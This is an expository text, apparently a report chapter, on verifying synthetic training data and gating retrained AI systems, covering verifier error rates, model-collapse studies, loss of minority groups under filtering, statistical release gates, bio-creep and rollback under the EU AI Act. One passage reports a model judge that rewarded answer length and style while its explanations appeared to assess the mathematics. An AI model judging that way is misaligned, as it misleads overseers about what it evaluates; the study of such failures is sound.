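Suppose a recruitment provider has a model summarise CVs, and 10% of the summaries contain an error. A verifier passes 95% of the good summaries and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, it passes 855 good and 20 bad, so about 2.3% of the accepted summaries contain an error. It also rejects 45 good summaries and 80 bad ones. To get 10,000 accepted summaries, the provider has to generate about 11,400.

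The verifier multiplies the ratio of bad to good records by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, whatever the ratio was before. If half the summaries had been wrong, 17% of those the verifier passed would still have been wrong. A second verifier with the same pass rates would reduce the error rate from 2.3% to 0.5%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

Somebody has to check a sample by hand to estimate the pass rates. A random sample of 400 summaries would contain only about 40 bad ones. If the verifier passed 20% of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about 12 percentage points, and errors could make up from about 1% to 3.6% of the accepted set. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,000 bad summaries.

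### Matching the verifier to the data

Verifiers are most reliable when a program can determine whether a record is correct. The table lists common tests and the errors they can miss.

| Record | Test | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output, such as a form in JSON format | A program parses it and compares it with the required structure | Correctly formatted fields with wrong values |
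| Computer code or a database query | A computer runs it against test cases | Faults that no test case triggers |
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker such as Lean checks every step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Answer based on a document | A program or model compares it with the source passage | Mistakes in the source |
| Text with no single right answer | A model judge scores it against written criteria | Faults that the judge and the generator share |
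| Case that needs expert judgement | A person reviews it | Faults that the reviewer overlooks or shares |

*Micius-Flash* (2026), the Micius Team's report on a language model for semiconductor engineering, describes a different combination of tests for each type of data. The team compiles and simulates generated hardware code and keeps only what passes. For knowledge questions, several strong models answer independently, and the team keeps a question only if their answers agree with the reference answer and the source. The team also discards image questions that a model can answer without the image, because even if they are correct, they would not teach a model anything about images.

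Agreement between models can be weaker evidence than it seems. If three models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only one question in 1,000. If they always get the same questions wrong, all three are wrong on 100 in 1,000. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between.

Human reviewers can assess qualities that no program can, but at two minutes per record, they would need more than 330 hours to check 10,000 records. It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for samples, doubtful cases and records where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

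### A documented pipeline

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software for building such pipelines. The software is open source, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the approach because it sells hardware and software for this kind of work.

The user defines each field of a record. The software samples values for some fields at random, such as the topic or difficulty level, a model writes others, and the rest hold test results. The user then generates a small preview, inspects accepted and rejected records, revises the design and starts the full run. Rejected records stay on file with their scores and the tests they failed, which helps the user find out whether the generator or the verifier was at fault.

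One pipeline produced training data for writing SQL database queries. It sampled an industry, a difficulty level and a task type, then had a model write a request, a database structure and a query. A validator checked each query's syntax, and five model judges scored the record. The tests rejected about 68% of 300,000 candidates, leaving 96,500. Another pipeline started from 50,000 paths through a database of facts and ended with about 7,000 usable records of an agent searching the web, a yield of 14%.

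Training on 9,949 verified JSON examples raised a model's accuracy on JSONSchemaBench, a test of structured output, from 80.2% to 86.9%. This gain shows that the finished dataset was useful. But Greco and colleagues do not compare this model with one trained on the unfiltered candidates, so their results do not show how much the verifier contributed.

A syntax check does not test whether a query has the right meaning. The security company CrowdStrike fine-tuned a model on its analysts' queries, paired with generated descriptions that had passed quality filters. The model's queries were syntactically valid 96% of the time, but their average score for meaning was only 2.5 out of 5.

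### Testing a whole batch

Records that are all correct can still make a poor training set. A model makes more mistakes on hard queries, so when the tests reject two thirds of the candidates, the rest may contain far fewer hard queries than the provider planned. Greco and colleagues recommend checking the distribution of the remaining records after filtering. If the mix is wrong, they change the source material and the sampled values instead of asking the model for more variety.

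Avoiding unnecessary rejections is better still. Suppose each record needs a start date and a later end date. If the software samples both at random and discards the impossible pairs, it will discard most of the late start dates. It can instead sample the end date from the days after the start date, which makes every pair valid.

The AI Act does not prescribe these checks, but for a high-risk system, Article 10 requires the records that remain after filtering to be representative.

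A trial training run tests the batch more directly. In *Micius-Flash*, the team fine-tunes a model on a small amount of the new data and evaluates it independently, always with the same settings. It breaks the results down by subject and difficulty and traces failures to their causes. The team looks for more sources if the data did not cover a subject, and corrects the records if the questions were ambiguous or the answers wrong. The team does not report how much these trial runs improved the final model.

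Small trials can easily miss harm to a small group. If two models each score about 80% on 200 test cases from that group, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about four percentage points. A drop of less than eight points would be hard to distinguish from chance, although testing both models on the same cases makes smaller drops easier to detect. A trial also covers only one round of training, so it cannot reveal damage that builds up over several generations.

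### Evidence that verification can prevent collapse

In theory, a mediocre verifier can be enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a simple classifier that sorts records into two equally common classes. The inputs are real, but a model supplied the labels, and a fraction p of the labels is wrong. The verifier passes a share φ of the correct records and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes as accurate as possible if p is below

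p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

When p, the share of generated records that are wrong, reaches p*, the accepted set contains as many wrong records as correct ones. This threshold is 50% without a verifier and about 83% with the pass rates from the CV example. If p is above p*, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right answers.

The proof assumes that the verifier's decisions on different records are independent and that its pass rates are the same for both classes. It also assumes unlimited data, so that the correct majority outweighs the errors. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with limited data, a weak verifier worked best when the classifier trained on about 10,000 accepted records, and accuracy fell when more were added. A provider should therefore test the verifier with training sets of more than one size, because one that is good enough for a small set may not be for a large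 one.

Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers of a matrix, and a computer can check them exactly. After training on 200,000 correct examples, the model was within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model could not pick out its good answers.

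Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even with 10 million unverified answers, 50 times the original training set, the new model did worse than the first. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. With a much weaker verifier, the new model still overtook the first, at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. They describe this value as close to the first model's error rate, but at a tolerance of 1% that rate was about 80%, so the theory seems to predict the direction of the effect better than the exact turning point.

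In their second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. One verifier kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these outperformed one trained on all the human summaries.

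This result has limited practical use because the verifier needed a human summary of every article, and a developer who had those would not need synthetic ones. The verifier and the final test also both counted shared words, so the verifier selected for what the test measured.

Without the human summaries, Llama-3 was no better as a verifier than random selection, although it is newer than Llama-2 and wrote better summaries. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries, and the resulting model outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn, and that the extra articles contributed new information. A provider therefore cannot assume that the strongest model is the best judge. The provider can estimate p* on a labelled sample before training, and in these experiments a higher p* went with better results.

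### Convergence towards the verifier

Over many rounds of retraining, a model moves towards whatever its verifier accepts. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier accepts a record if its label is close enough to the prediction from a set of reference weights, which may differ from the true weights. In each round, the current model generates labels, the verifier filters them, and the next model trains only on the accepted records.

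Filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the reference. On average, each round multiplies the distance between the model and the reference by a factor below one, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted records keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model converges to the reference. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change where the model ends up.

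Suppose the true weight of a variable is 1.0, the first model estimates 0.7, and the verifier's reference value is 1.2. If each round halves the distance to the reference, the estimate moves to 0.95, then to 1.08 and 1.14, and approaches 1.2. The error falls from 0.30 to 0.05 in the first round and then rises toward 0.20. A provider that evaluated only the first round would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

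The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the inputs follow a fixed set of independent directions. Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit. The Fréchet Inception Distance to real images fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Image quality deteriorated severely without the verifier.

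The best verifier was trained on those 60,000 real images, so the generator learned indirectly from data the developers already had. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and the weakest ones did not stop the generator from getting worse.

A third experiment, with a small language model and news summaries, again used human summaries as the standard. With filtering, scores rose over the early rounds and then levelled off. Without it, they fluctuated around the starting value for 15 rounds but did not collapse, so in this case the verifier improved scores but was not needed to prevent collapse.

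*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives a general reason for these results. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. A model that trains only on its own output therefore cannot gain information about its task, and may lose some. An outside verifier can add information, but only as much as it supplies beyond what the model already contains. The argument does not predict how much a particular verifier will help, and an inaccurate verifier can pass on its errors.

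The trained filter that Han and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it pulls a model towards an estimate based on the filter's labelled examples. Their proof also assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero, which normally requires sample sizes to keep growing, if only slowly.

### When a perfect verifier does not help

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can leave a model unchanged. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the verifier passes only correct answers that the model already gives. Retraining on those answers repeats what the model already does and provides no correct answers to the questions the model gets wrong.

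*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyzes this kind of testing for linear regression. A model estimated from n real records with d variables has a typical prediction error of about √(d/n). The model then generates labels for new inputs and adds random noise of size σ. The verifier compares each label with the correct value and passes it if the two are within δ of each other.

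With enough noise, some labels land near the truth by chance even where the model was wrong. The verifier keeps these labels, and training on them corrects the model. If the noise σ is large compared with both the verifier's tolerance δ and the model's own error, and all the weights are retrained, the error inherited from the first model is multiplied by about (δ/σ)⁴. Halving δ then reduces that error to about a sixteenth, but the verifier also passes only about half as many records.

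In Sheen and Zhou's simulations, n was 2,000 and d was 20, so the typical error was 0.1. The model generated three million labels. When the noise was smaller than δ and δ was smaller than 0.1, the new model was hardly better than the old one. Too much noise increased the error, so an intermediate amount worked best. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to a language model's sampling temperature. A low temperature may therefore make verified data less useful, even if it makes each answer more likely to pass.

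They also examined partial fine-tuning, in which developers retrain only some of the parameters and freeze the rest. Making the verifier stricter reduced the error at first, then increased it. The frozen parameters still contained errors, and a very strict verifier left too few records to average out their effect. When developers retrain all the parameters repeatedly, a sufficiently strict verifier shrinks the initial error by a constant factor in each round.

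These results describe a best case, because the verifier knows every correct value. They also require far more generated records than real ones. Their practical value is probably as a warning that a provider cannot judge a verifier only by the accuracy of the records it accepts, but also has to check which questions remain after filtering.

### How a verifier can remove a group

Suppose a group makes up 5% of a lender's records. The verifier passes 70% of the group's good records and 95% of everyone else's, perhaps because seasonal incomes look like mistakes. For simplicity, suppose all the records are good. After one round of filtering, the group's share is

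(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.7%

If each new model reproduces the share in its training data and the lender filters its output in the same way, this share falls to about 1.1% after five rounds and 0.25% after ten. Yet the verifier passes nearly 94% of good records overall in the first round, so its average performance gives little sign of a problem.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show that a similar process can make accumulation fail, although accumulation otherwise preserves most of the variance in simple models. They consider a hospital or bank that compares synthetic records with its own narrow data and keeps the most similar ones. In their model, the data follow a normal distribution and selection always favours records near one fixed target. Each round adds records clustered around the target, so the original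 records make up a shrinking share of the pool. The pool's mean moves to the target, and its variance goes to zero.

The variance falls in proportion to a negative power of the number of rounds, or faster. If the power is −0.5, for example, about a tenth of the variance remains after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000. This is slower than the collapse under replacement, but the variance still approaches zero.

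The researchers also tested selection with diffusion models that generate images. Ten parties each held a heavily skewed part of the real images as a reference. In each round, the model generated four times as many images as needed, and a selection rule chose which to keep. The table shows the results after ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of objects and animals, and CelebA, a dataset of faces. A lower distance means better images, and a higher recall means the images cover more of the variety in the real data. The last two rows show the researchers' own methods, which combine information from all ten parties.

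| Rule for choosing images | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 recall | CelebA distance | CelebA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters of generated images | 102 | 0.40 | 87 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the average reference image | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Similar covariance to the reference images | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Closest to a shared average of all parties' data | 85 | 0.57 | 75 | 0.62 |
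| Scores from all parties | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three standard rules covered less variety than random choice, and two of them also produced worse images. On faces, all three did better than random choice. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are similar enough for even a skewed reference to capture their basic features. The standard rules also reduced the damage when each party's reference was a representative sample, so the harm seems to come from the narrow reference rather than from selection itself.

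The researchers trained the first generator on 50,000 images but did not keep those images in the pool for later rounds, which made the test harsher. A developer who keeps the original data would probably lose variety more slowly.

### Restoring the balance

The simplest remedy is a quota for each group. To end up with 10,000 accepted records, 500 of them from the group in the lending example, the lender can generate about 710 records for that group and 10,000 for everyone else, then filter the two sets separately. Yi and colleagues did this with the digits because the ones easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated the accepted images. The lender could also keep the accepted records and give each one from the group about 1.36 times the weight of the others.

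Quotas require the lender to know which group a record belongs to, and the law restricts that for characteristics such as ethnicity. They also correct only the number of records. If the verifier rejects the beekeepers with the most irregular incomes, the quota will be filled with beekeepers with steadier incomes. To detect this, the lender has to compare accepted and rejected records within the group, or have a person review some of the rejections.

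Real data also limits the loss. If half of each training set is real records in which the group still makes up 5%, the group's overall share settles at about 4%.

An institution with narrow data can also test synthetic records against data held by others. Qiao and colleagues propose two ways for hospitals or banks to do this together without exchanging raw data. Both use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into another. In the more effective version, the parties exchange artificial points that lie between their real data and the synthetic records. These points are used to give every record a score for each party. The selection method then favours a set of records that serves all parties, and gives less credit to records that resemble those already chosen.

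In the other version, the parties compute a kind of average of their datasets as a common reference, which they can reuse for each new batch. With ten parties and 200,000 candidates, one round of selection took about 45 seconds with the first version and 41 with the second, excluding communication between the parties.

If most of the parties have similar gaps in their data, or some of them manipulate their contributions, the shared reference will introduce the same bias for every party. The artificial points also have no formal privacy guarantee unless the parties add protection, such as calibrated random noise.

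### Data without a reliable verifier

For many kinds of data, no program can establish whether a record is correct, so a provider may use a model to judge records against written criteria. Li and colleagues argue that the provider should keep this judge fixed while the other model changes. In one of their experiments, a judge had to infer the criteria from a conversation and was repeatedly retrained on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer and fewer answers until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had stayed the same and each round of criticism looked reasonable by itself.

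Random mistakes by a judge seem to do less harm than consistent ones. Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each, and its verdicts on every criterion stayed the same across all 16 runs for only 24% of the answers. Training with this judge still worked well, presumably because the random errors largely cancelled out.

Another judge learned to reward length and style because its correct examples all came from a model that wrote long, detailed answers, and its incorrect ones from a model that wrote short answers. In its explanations, it still appeared to assess the mathematics, and only a separate, balanced test showed that its accuracy had stopped improving. The problem disappeared when the researchers balanced the examples. They describe both cases briefly, as part of ongoing work, so the cases are useful warnings but do not show how often judges fail.

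A provider can therefore keep a set of human-labelled records and test the judge on it regularly, measuring the pass rate for each group separately. The set should include good records in an unusual style and bad ones that read well. If the judge gets worse, the provider can correct it against these labels instead of the judge's own earlier verdicts.

Sometimes the provider can change the task so that part of the output can be checked. A model that summarises CVs could quote the line that supports each claim, and a program could confirm that the line appears in the CV. A person or a second model would only have to check whether the quotation supports the claim. The provider can give anything that still can't be checked a low weight or leave it out of the training set.

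No judge can verify a generated label for an outcome nobody has observed, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender needs real outcomes for those labels, which it can get, for example, by approving some applicants at random.

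## Testing a retrained system before release

A retrained model can be worse than its predecessor even if every record in its training set passed a check. The accepted records may be unbalanced, the training run may go wrong, or the feedback loop may have distorted the data in a way nobody tested for. A provider can therefore add a gate that compares the retrained system with the deployed version on cases the loop has not influenced. The provider then releases the retrained system only if it meets conditions set beforehand.

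A validation gate for a retrained system needs a protected test set, a test for improvement, a limit on new errors, results broken down by group, a record of each decision and a way to restore the old version. Article 15(4) does not prescribe any of these.

### Cases the loop has not touched

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier that retrains itself and keeps a small set of test examples permanently out of the training data. Any drop on this set, in overall accuracy or on the most important categories, blocks the release. A candidate that passes and improves enough can go live without human approval.

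If the old system influenced the labels of the test cases, a retrained system can score well by agreeing with the old one, even when those cases were kept out of its training data. One solution in medicine, described in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), is a hold-out group of patients who have access to the same treatments as everyone else but whose doctors do not see the model's risk scores. Developers then update the model using only this group's data. Comparing the hold-out group with the other patients also shows whether the scores help patients, as in a clinical trial.

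Patients in the hold-out group miss any benefit of the scores, but a group that is too small produces a worse model for everyone else. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) finds that making the group slightly too large is generally better than making it too small, because the harm from extra patients grows at most in proportion to their number, while the harm from having too few can grow faster. The paper strongly recommends planning updates before the first deployment.

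A lender's test set needs some randomly approved applicants or outside data in addition to a hold-out group. With a hold-out group alone, the lender would still have no repayment records for refused applicants.

### Newly wrong answers

An update can improve average accuracy while getting many cases wrong that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open language models. Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, but it missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. It must therefore have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same update lost only 2.6% of the formerly correct answers.

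Some of the correct multiple-choice answers that the newer model lost were probably lucky guesses, since the older model tended to be less confident in them. Even so, a new version's better average performance doesn't help an applicant it wrongly refuses.

The gate can test for improvement by counting only the cases that exactly one version gets right. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these cases. McNemar's test is based on this idea, and *BRIDGE* (2026) describes it as a way to compare two trained models on the same cases. With 20 such cases, the retrained version has to be right on at least 15 for the probability of doing that well by chance to be below 5%.

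*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses an exact test of this kind in the release gate for a language model that trains on tasks it proposes itself. The test counts each family of related tasks only once, presumably because a model that solves one is likely to solve the others. The gate also blocks a candidate if its accuracy on any earlier release's test set drops by more than five percentage points.

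### Proof of harm and proof of safety

A gate can block only candidates shown to be worse than the deployed model, or admit only candidates shown to be not much worse. The second rule is called a non-inferiority test. The two rules lead to very different results when the test set is small. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which a candidate is truly 20 points worse than the deployed model, the provider tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 10 points. The first rule has a 56% chance of releasing this candidate, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

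*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) presents a tool for testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its simulations also show that small tests can miss a real drop in quality. A simple gate compared each candidate's observed pass rate with the baseline's and allowed a small drop. With 20 to 200 test items, it released between 29% and 42% of the candidates that were truly worse. The tool's stricter gate still released between 22% and 35% of them, and it held back a quarter to a half of the candidates whose quality had not changed.

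The reliability of a release gate, like that of a verifier for single records, depends on how many candidates are good and whether the gate's tests tend to make the same mistakes. In one calculation in *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), misjudging the correlation between tests by a factor of two mattered more than changing the number of tests a candidate must pass by one.

### Results by group

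*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of an HR department that regularly retrains a program on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but how well the program performs for different demographic groups may still change.

An overall limit can hide such a shift. A gate that allows 0.5% of formerly correct answers to become wrong allows 50 in 10,000. All 50 could fall on a group with 500 of those answers, which would then lose 10% of them. The provider therefore needs a limit for each group, and enough cases to test it. To show with 95% confidence that a group has lost fewer than 5% of its correct answers, the provider needs 59 of the group's formerly correct cases, all still answered correctly.

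The choice between the two rules matters even more when the provider tests many groups, because statisticians usually demand stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. If the provider blocks release only on proof of harm, this higher standard makes a bad candidate easier to release. If the provider requires proof of safety, the higher standard makes release harder, and the deployed version stays in place when the evidence is insufficient.

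A validation gate on one system can also miss harm in another. In a second example from CERRE, a hospital's risk model gets a routine update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. One other system uses the model's scores to advise on anaesthesia, and another uses them to set alarm thresholds. Both may now receive scores outside the range their providers tested, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

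### A gate with measured results

Akhtyamov simulated credit screening, reported in detail what such a gate admitted and rejected, and related the results to Article 15(1) and (4). The simulated system checks alerts about company owners. It flags an owner if the type of alert counts under the rules and the owner holds at least 25% of the company. Partway through a stream of 23,000 alerts, the authorities reinterpret the rule. They raise the threshold, exclude some types of alert, or count ownership through a whole chain of companies, so that a person who owns half of a company that owns 40% of a second company is counted as owning 20% of the second.

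The old check then flags too many people, and a program proposes changes to it. Akhtyamov tested each reinterpretation at three levels of severity, with ten runs each, 90 in total.

If wrong flags prompted a proposal, the gate looks at the n past cases that the system should have cleared. Let b be the number that only the deployed version gets wrong and c the number that only the candidate gets wrong. The reduction in errors is g = (b − c)/n, and the gate admits the candidate if

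g − 1.96√v > 0 and r ≤ 0.005

Here v = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³ is the estimated variance of g, and r is the share of all formerly correct cases that the candidate gets wrong. The first condition requires an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. The second limits newly wrong answers of either kind to 0.5%.

One rejected proposal would have stopped the system from flagging people whom an authority had formally designated. It removed 287 wrong flags and added 4 among 4,561 cases, a clear reduction of 6.2 percentage points. But it also made 864 of 6,696 formerly correct cases (12.9%) wrong, because the system no longer flagged designated owners it should have flagged. A proposal to calculate ownership along the chain later passed the gate. It reduced wrong flags by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31% of the correct cases wrong.

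Overall, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidates, none of them harmful. It rejected 5,640 because they showed no clear improvement and 1,665 because they introduced too many new errors. Without the gate, the system admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one setting it missed 79.7% on average, even though its rate of wrong flags was 2.0%, as low as a correctly updated system's. With the gate, it missed 1.8% in that setting.

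The gate admitted no harmful changes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Akhtyamov assigned past cases alternately to the gate's test set and a held-back checking set. A change that passes on one will almost always pass on the other. The comparison with the ungated system is more informative. A fixed rule with 2% random errors made the decisions, not a language model, and the proposals came from a predefined list that included the correct change.

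The gate also depends on up-to-date labels. When it used labels from before the reinterpretation, it rejected all 8,490 candidate changes, including the exactly correct one, which came up 470 times. Someone therefore has to write the new interpretation as a program and use it to relabel the old cases. Even with correct labels, the gate blocked the correct change in five of ten runs in the hardest setting, because random errors pushed the share of newly wrong answers above the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% let the correct change through in all ten runs without admitting a harmful one. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the limit to the expected noise.

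Akhtyamov cites the limit on newly wrong answers, the held-back cases and the rate of missed flags as evidence for Article 15(1) and (4). These bear directly on the accuracy and robustness that Article 15(1) requires, but their link to Article 15(4) is weaker. The gate stops the system from adapting to a one-sided record of its own errors, but the simulated data contain no protected characteristics, so the study cannot show whether the gate limits biased outputs. Akhtyamov lists bias as a gap, and no authority has reviewed the design.

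### Applying the rule to retraining

Akhtyamov deliberately excludes retraining. A reviewer can see the purpose of an edit to a system's instructions or checks by reading it, but can't do the same for retraining, which changes millions of parameters. Retraining can alter the answer to any case, so the test set has to cover everything the system does, including rare cases.

The provider also needs a different source of labels. In the simulation, a program could relabel every past case because a written rule determined the right answer. A lender has to wait for real outcomes because no such rule determines who will repay a loan. If a scheduled retraining has no particular error to correct, as may happen, the provider has to choose in advance how to measure improvement.

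The limit of 0.5% would probably be too strict as well. Even the lowest rate of newly wrong answers that Sheng and Lu found, 2.6%, was five times as high. They compared entirely new versions, though, and a quarterly retraining should change less. A provider can estimate the normal variation by training two models on the same data with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) and counting how often the models disagree.

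*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue of tests from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for AI, recommends saving the new data and the model version after each retraining step. It also recommends testing the system on both old and new data to detect whether it has forgotten what it learned earlier.

### Why one good run does not vouch for the next

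Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) show in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* why it is risky for a provider to test its training procedure thoroughly once and then trust it. They define a "recipe" as everything except chance that determines the result of training, including the data. They fine-tuned nine language models to recognise invented answers, using four sizes of training set, which gave 36 recipes. They repeated each recipe 59 times with different random seeds, for a total of 2,124 runs.

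With one recipe, most runs reached about 97% accuracy, but 12 of the 59 fell below the required 70%, several of them close to chance. The average was 88.4%, though almost no run scored near that. Of the 27 recipes that averaged above 70%, 15 fell below 70% in more than one in ten runs.

Choi and colleagues therefore count failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of N runs fails, the bound is

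U = 1 − δ^(1/N)

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With δ at 10%, one successful run only shows that the failure rate is below 90%. Five successful runs lower the bound to 37%, 22 to 9.9% and 59 to 3.8%. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, a provider would need 459 runs without a failure.

The bound applies only to the data used in the test runs. One recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question-answering data, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. A provider that retrains a system every quarter on new records uses a new recipe each time, so last quarter's bound does not apply to the new version. Data usually changes much less between quarters than between questions and dialogues, but the provider has to test whether the change affects the failure rate.

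Article 15 also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. For a system that retrains, Choi and colleagues interpret this figure as a property of the training procedure rather than of a single trained model. The Act does not explicitly require a failure rate, and the dozens of training runs needed to estimate one may be too expensive for a large model. For the smallest model Choi and colleagues studied, 59 runs took less than seven minutes. The random seed matters much less for simple statistical models, which are common in lending, because they often give nearly the same result every time.

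Each new model still needs its own test, even when the failure rate is low. The provider can use the failure rate to decide whether the procedure is worth keeping and to estimate how many attempts it will need.

### Test sets that wear out

Even a protected test set becomes less reliable with use. If a provider tests 20 candidates that are no better than the deployed model, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Retraining with new random seeds until a candidate passes has the same effect. Developers may also learn from the results which changes raise the score, and so adapt the model to the test set without training on it.

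One remedy is to test the candidate on cases that did not exist when it was trained. In *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a system for predicting cryptocurrency markets trains new models regularly, but a new model replaces the deployed one only if it passes a test on a later week of data. This avoided 414 replacements and gave better predictions than replacing the model automatically, but it added a delay of one week. A lender whose borrowers take two years to repay cannot wait for full results, though it might use early signs such as missed payments.

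A fixed test set still helps detect abilities the system has lost, but its labels can become outdated, as in Akhtyamov's simulation. A rule that rejects any drop in score would then block correct changes. The provider should therefore be able to correct the labels, as long as it records the reason and does not look at which version would benefit. It should then retest the old and new versions on the corrected set.

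### Slow decline across releases

A system that passes every comparison with its predecessor can still get steadily worse. If each update loses 0.5% of the correct answers and gains none, about 9.5% are lost after 20 updates. Akhtyamov's rule also requires one kind of error to decrease, but other kinds could still increase this way.

Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". A series of new drugs, each only slightly worse than the last, can end up far worse than the original. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update had to improve one measure and could worsen the other by up to five percentage points.

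In one simulation, each proposal worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching places each time. Every proposal was acceptable on its own, but after two of them both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the final specificity in percent, averaged over 50 repetitions. Sensitivity was almost the same.

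| Comparison required for approval | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| Latest approved version | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| Original version | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| All earlier approved versions | 78.1 | 79.9 |

Comparing each candidate with both the original and the latest version prevents most of the slow decline across updates. The original alone is a poor standard once the system has improved, because an update can be much worse than the latest version and still beat the original. The provider has to run the original on the current test cases, since its old score may come from easier cases.

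The policy in the last row compares each candidate with every approved version, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. It also limits the total risk of wrong approvals over a period, however many tests are run. This makes approval slower. When all proposals were large improvements, specificity averaged 75.3% over the whole simulation under this policy, compared with 77.0% when candidates only had to beat the latest version.

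The policy failed when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the models kept reversing, ending with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) considers methods for changing conditions, but notes that some guarantee only that the approved updates do nearly as well as the best available sequence, which may itself be poor. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

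### Recording decisions and going back

The provider needs a record of rejected candidates as well as released ones, because the number of attempts affects how convincing a pass is. Akhtyamov's gate writes each decision to a log before deployment. Every entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, so the codes no longer match if someone removes or reorders an entry. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the record of a release also lists its parent version, datasets, training settings and full gate results, and nobody can overwrite the record. The software releases a candidate only if the version it was tested against is still deployed.

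The same software can switch back to the version from which the current one was trained. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) lists rollback as one of three responses to a decline in a system's performance. Before retraining, its method checks that the data have changed, that enough new labels are available and that the decline is serious. Because retraining may not help even then, the new model first handles a limited part of the live traffic in a canary test.

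After a provider rolls back to an earlier version, the faulty version's outputs can still affect later models through the training data. If a faulty recruitment model ran for three months, its rankings influenced the hiring records from that period, and the next model may learn from them. The provider has to know which version influenced each record so that it can exclude the affected records or give them less weight. It may also need to review decisions about applicants whom the faulty version rejected.

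The old version may no longer be suitable either, for example because the law has changed since its release. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore also recommend a procedure for a controlled shutdown of the system. For a recruitment program, this could mean that recruiters read all the applications themselves until a new version passes.

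## Worked example of a recruitment system that retrains on its own output

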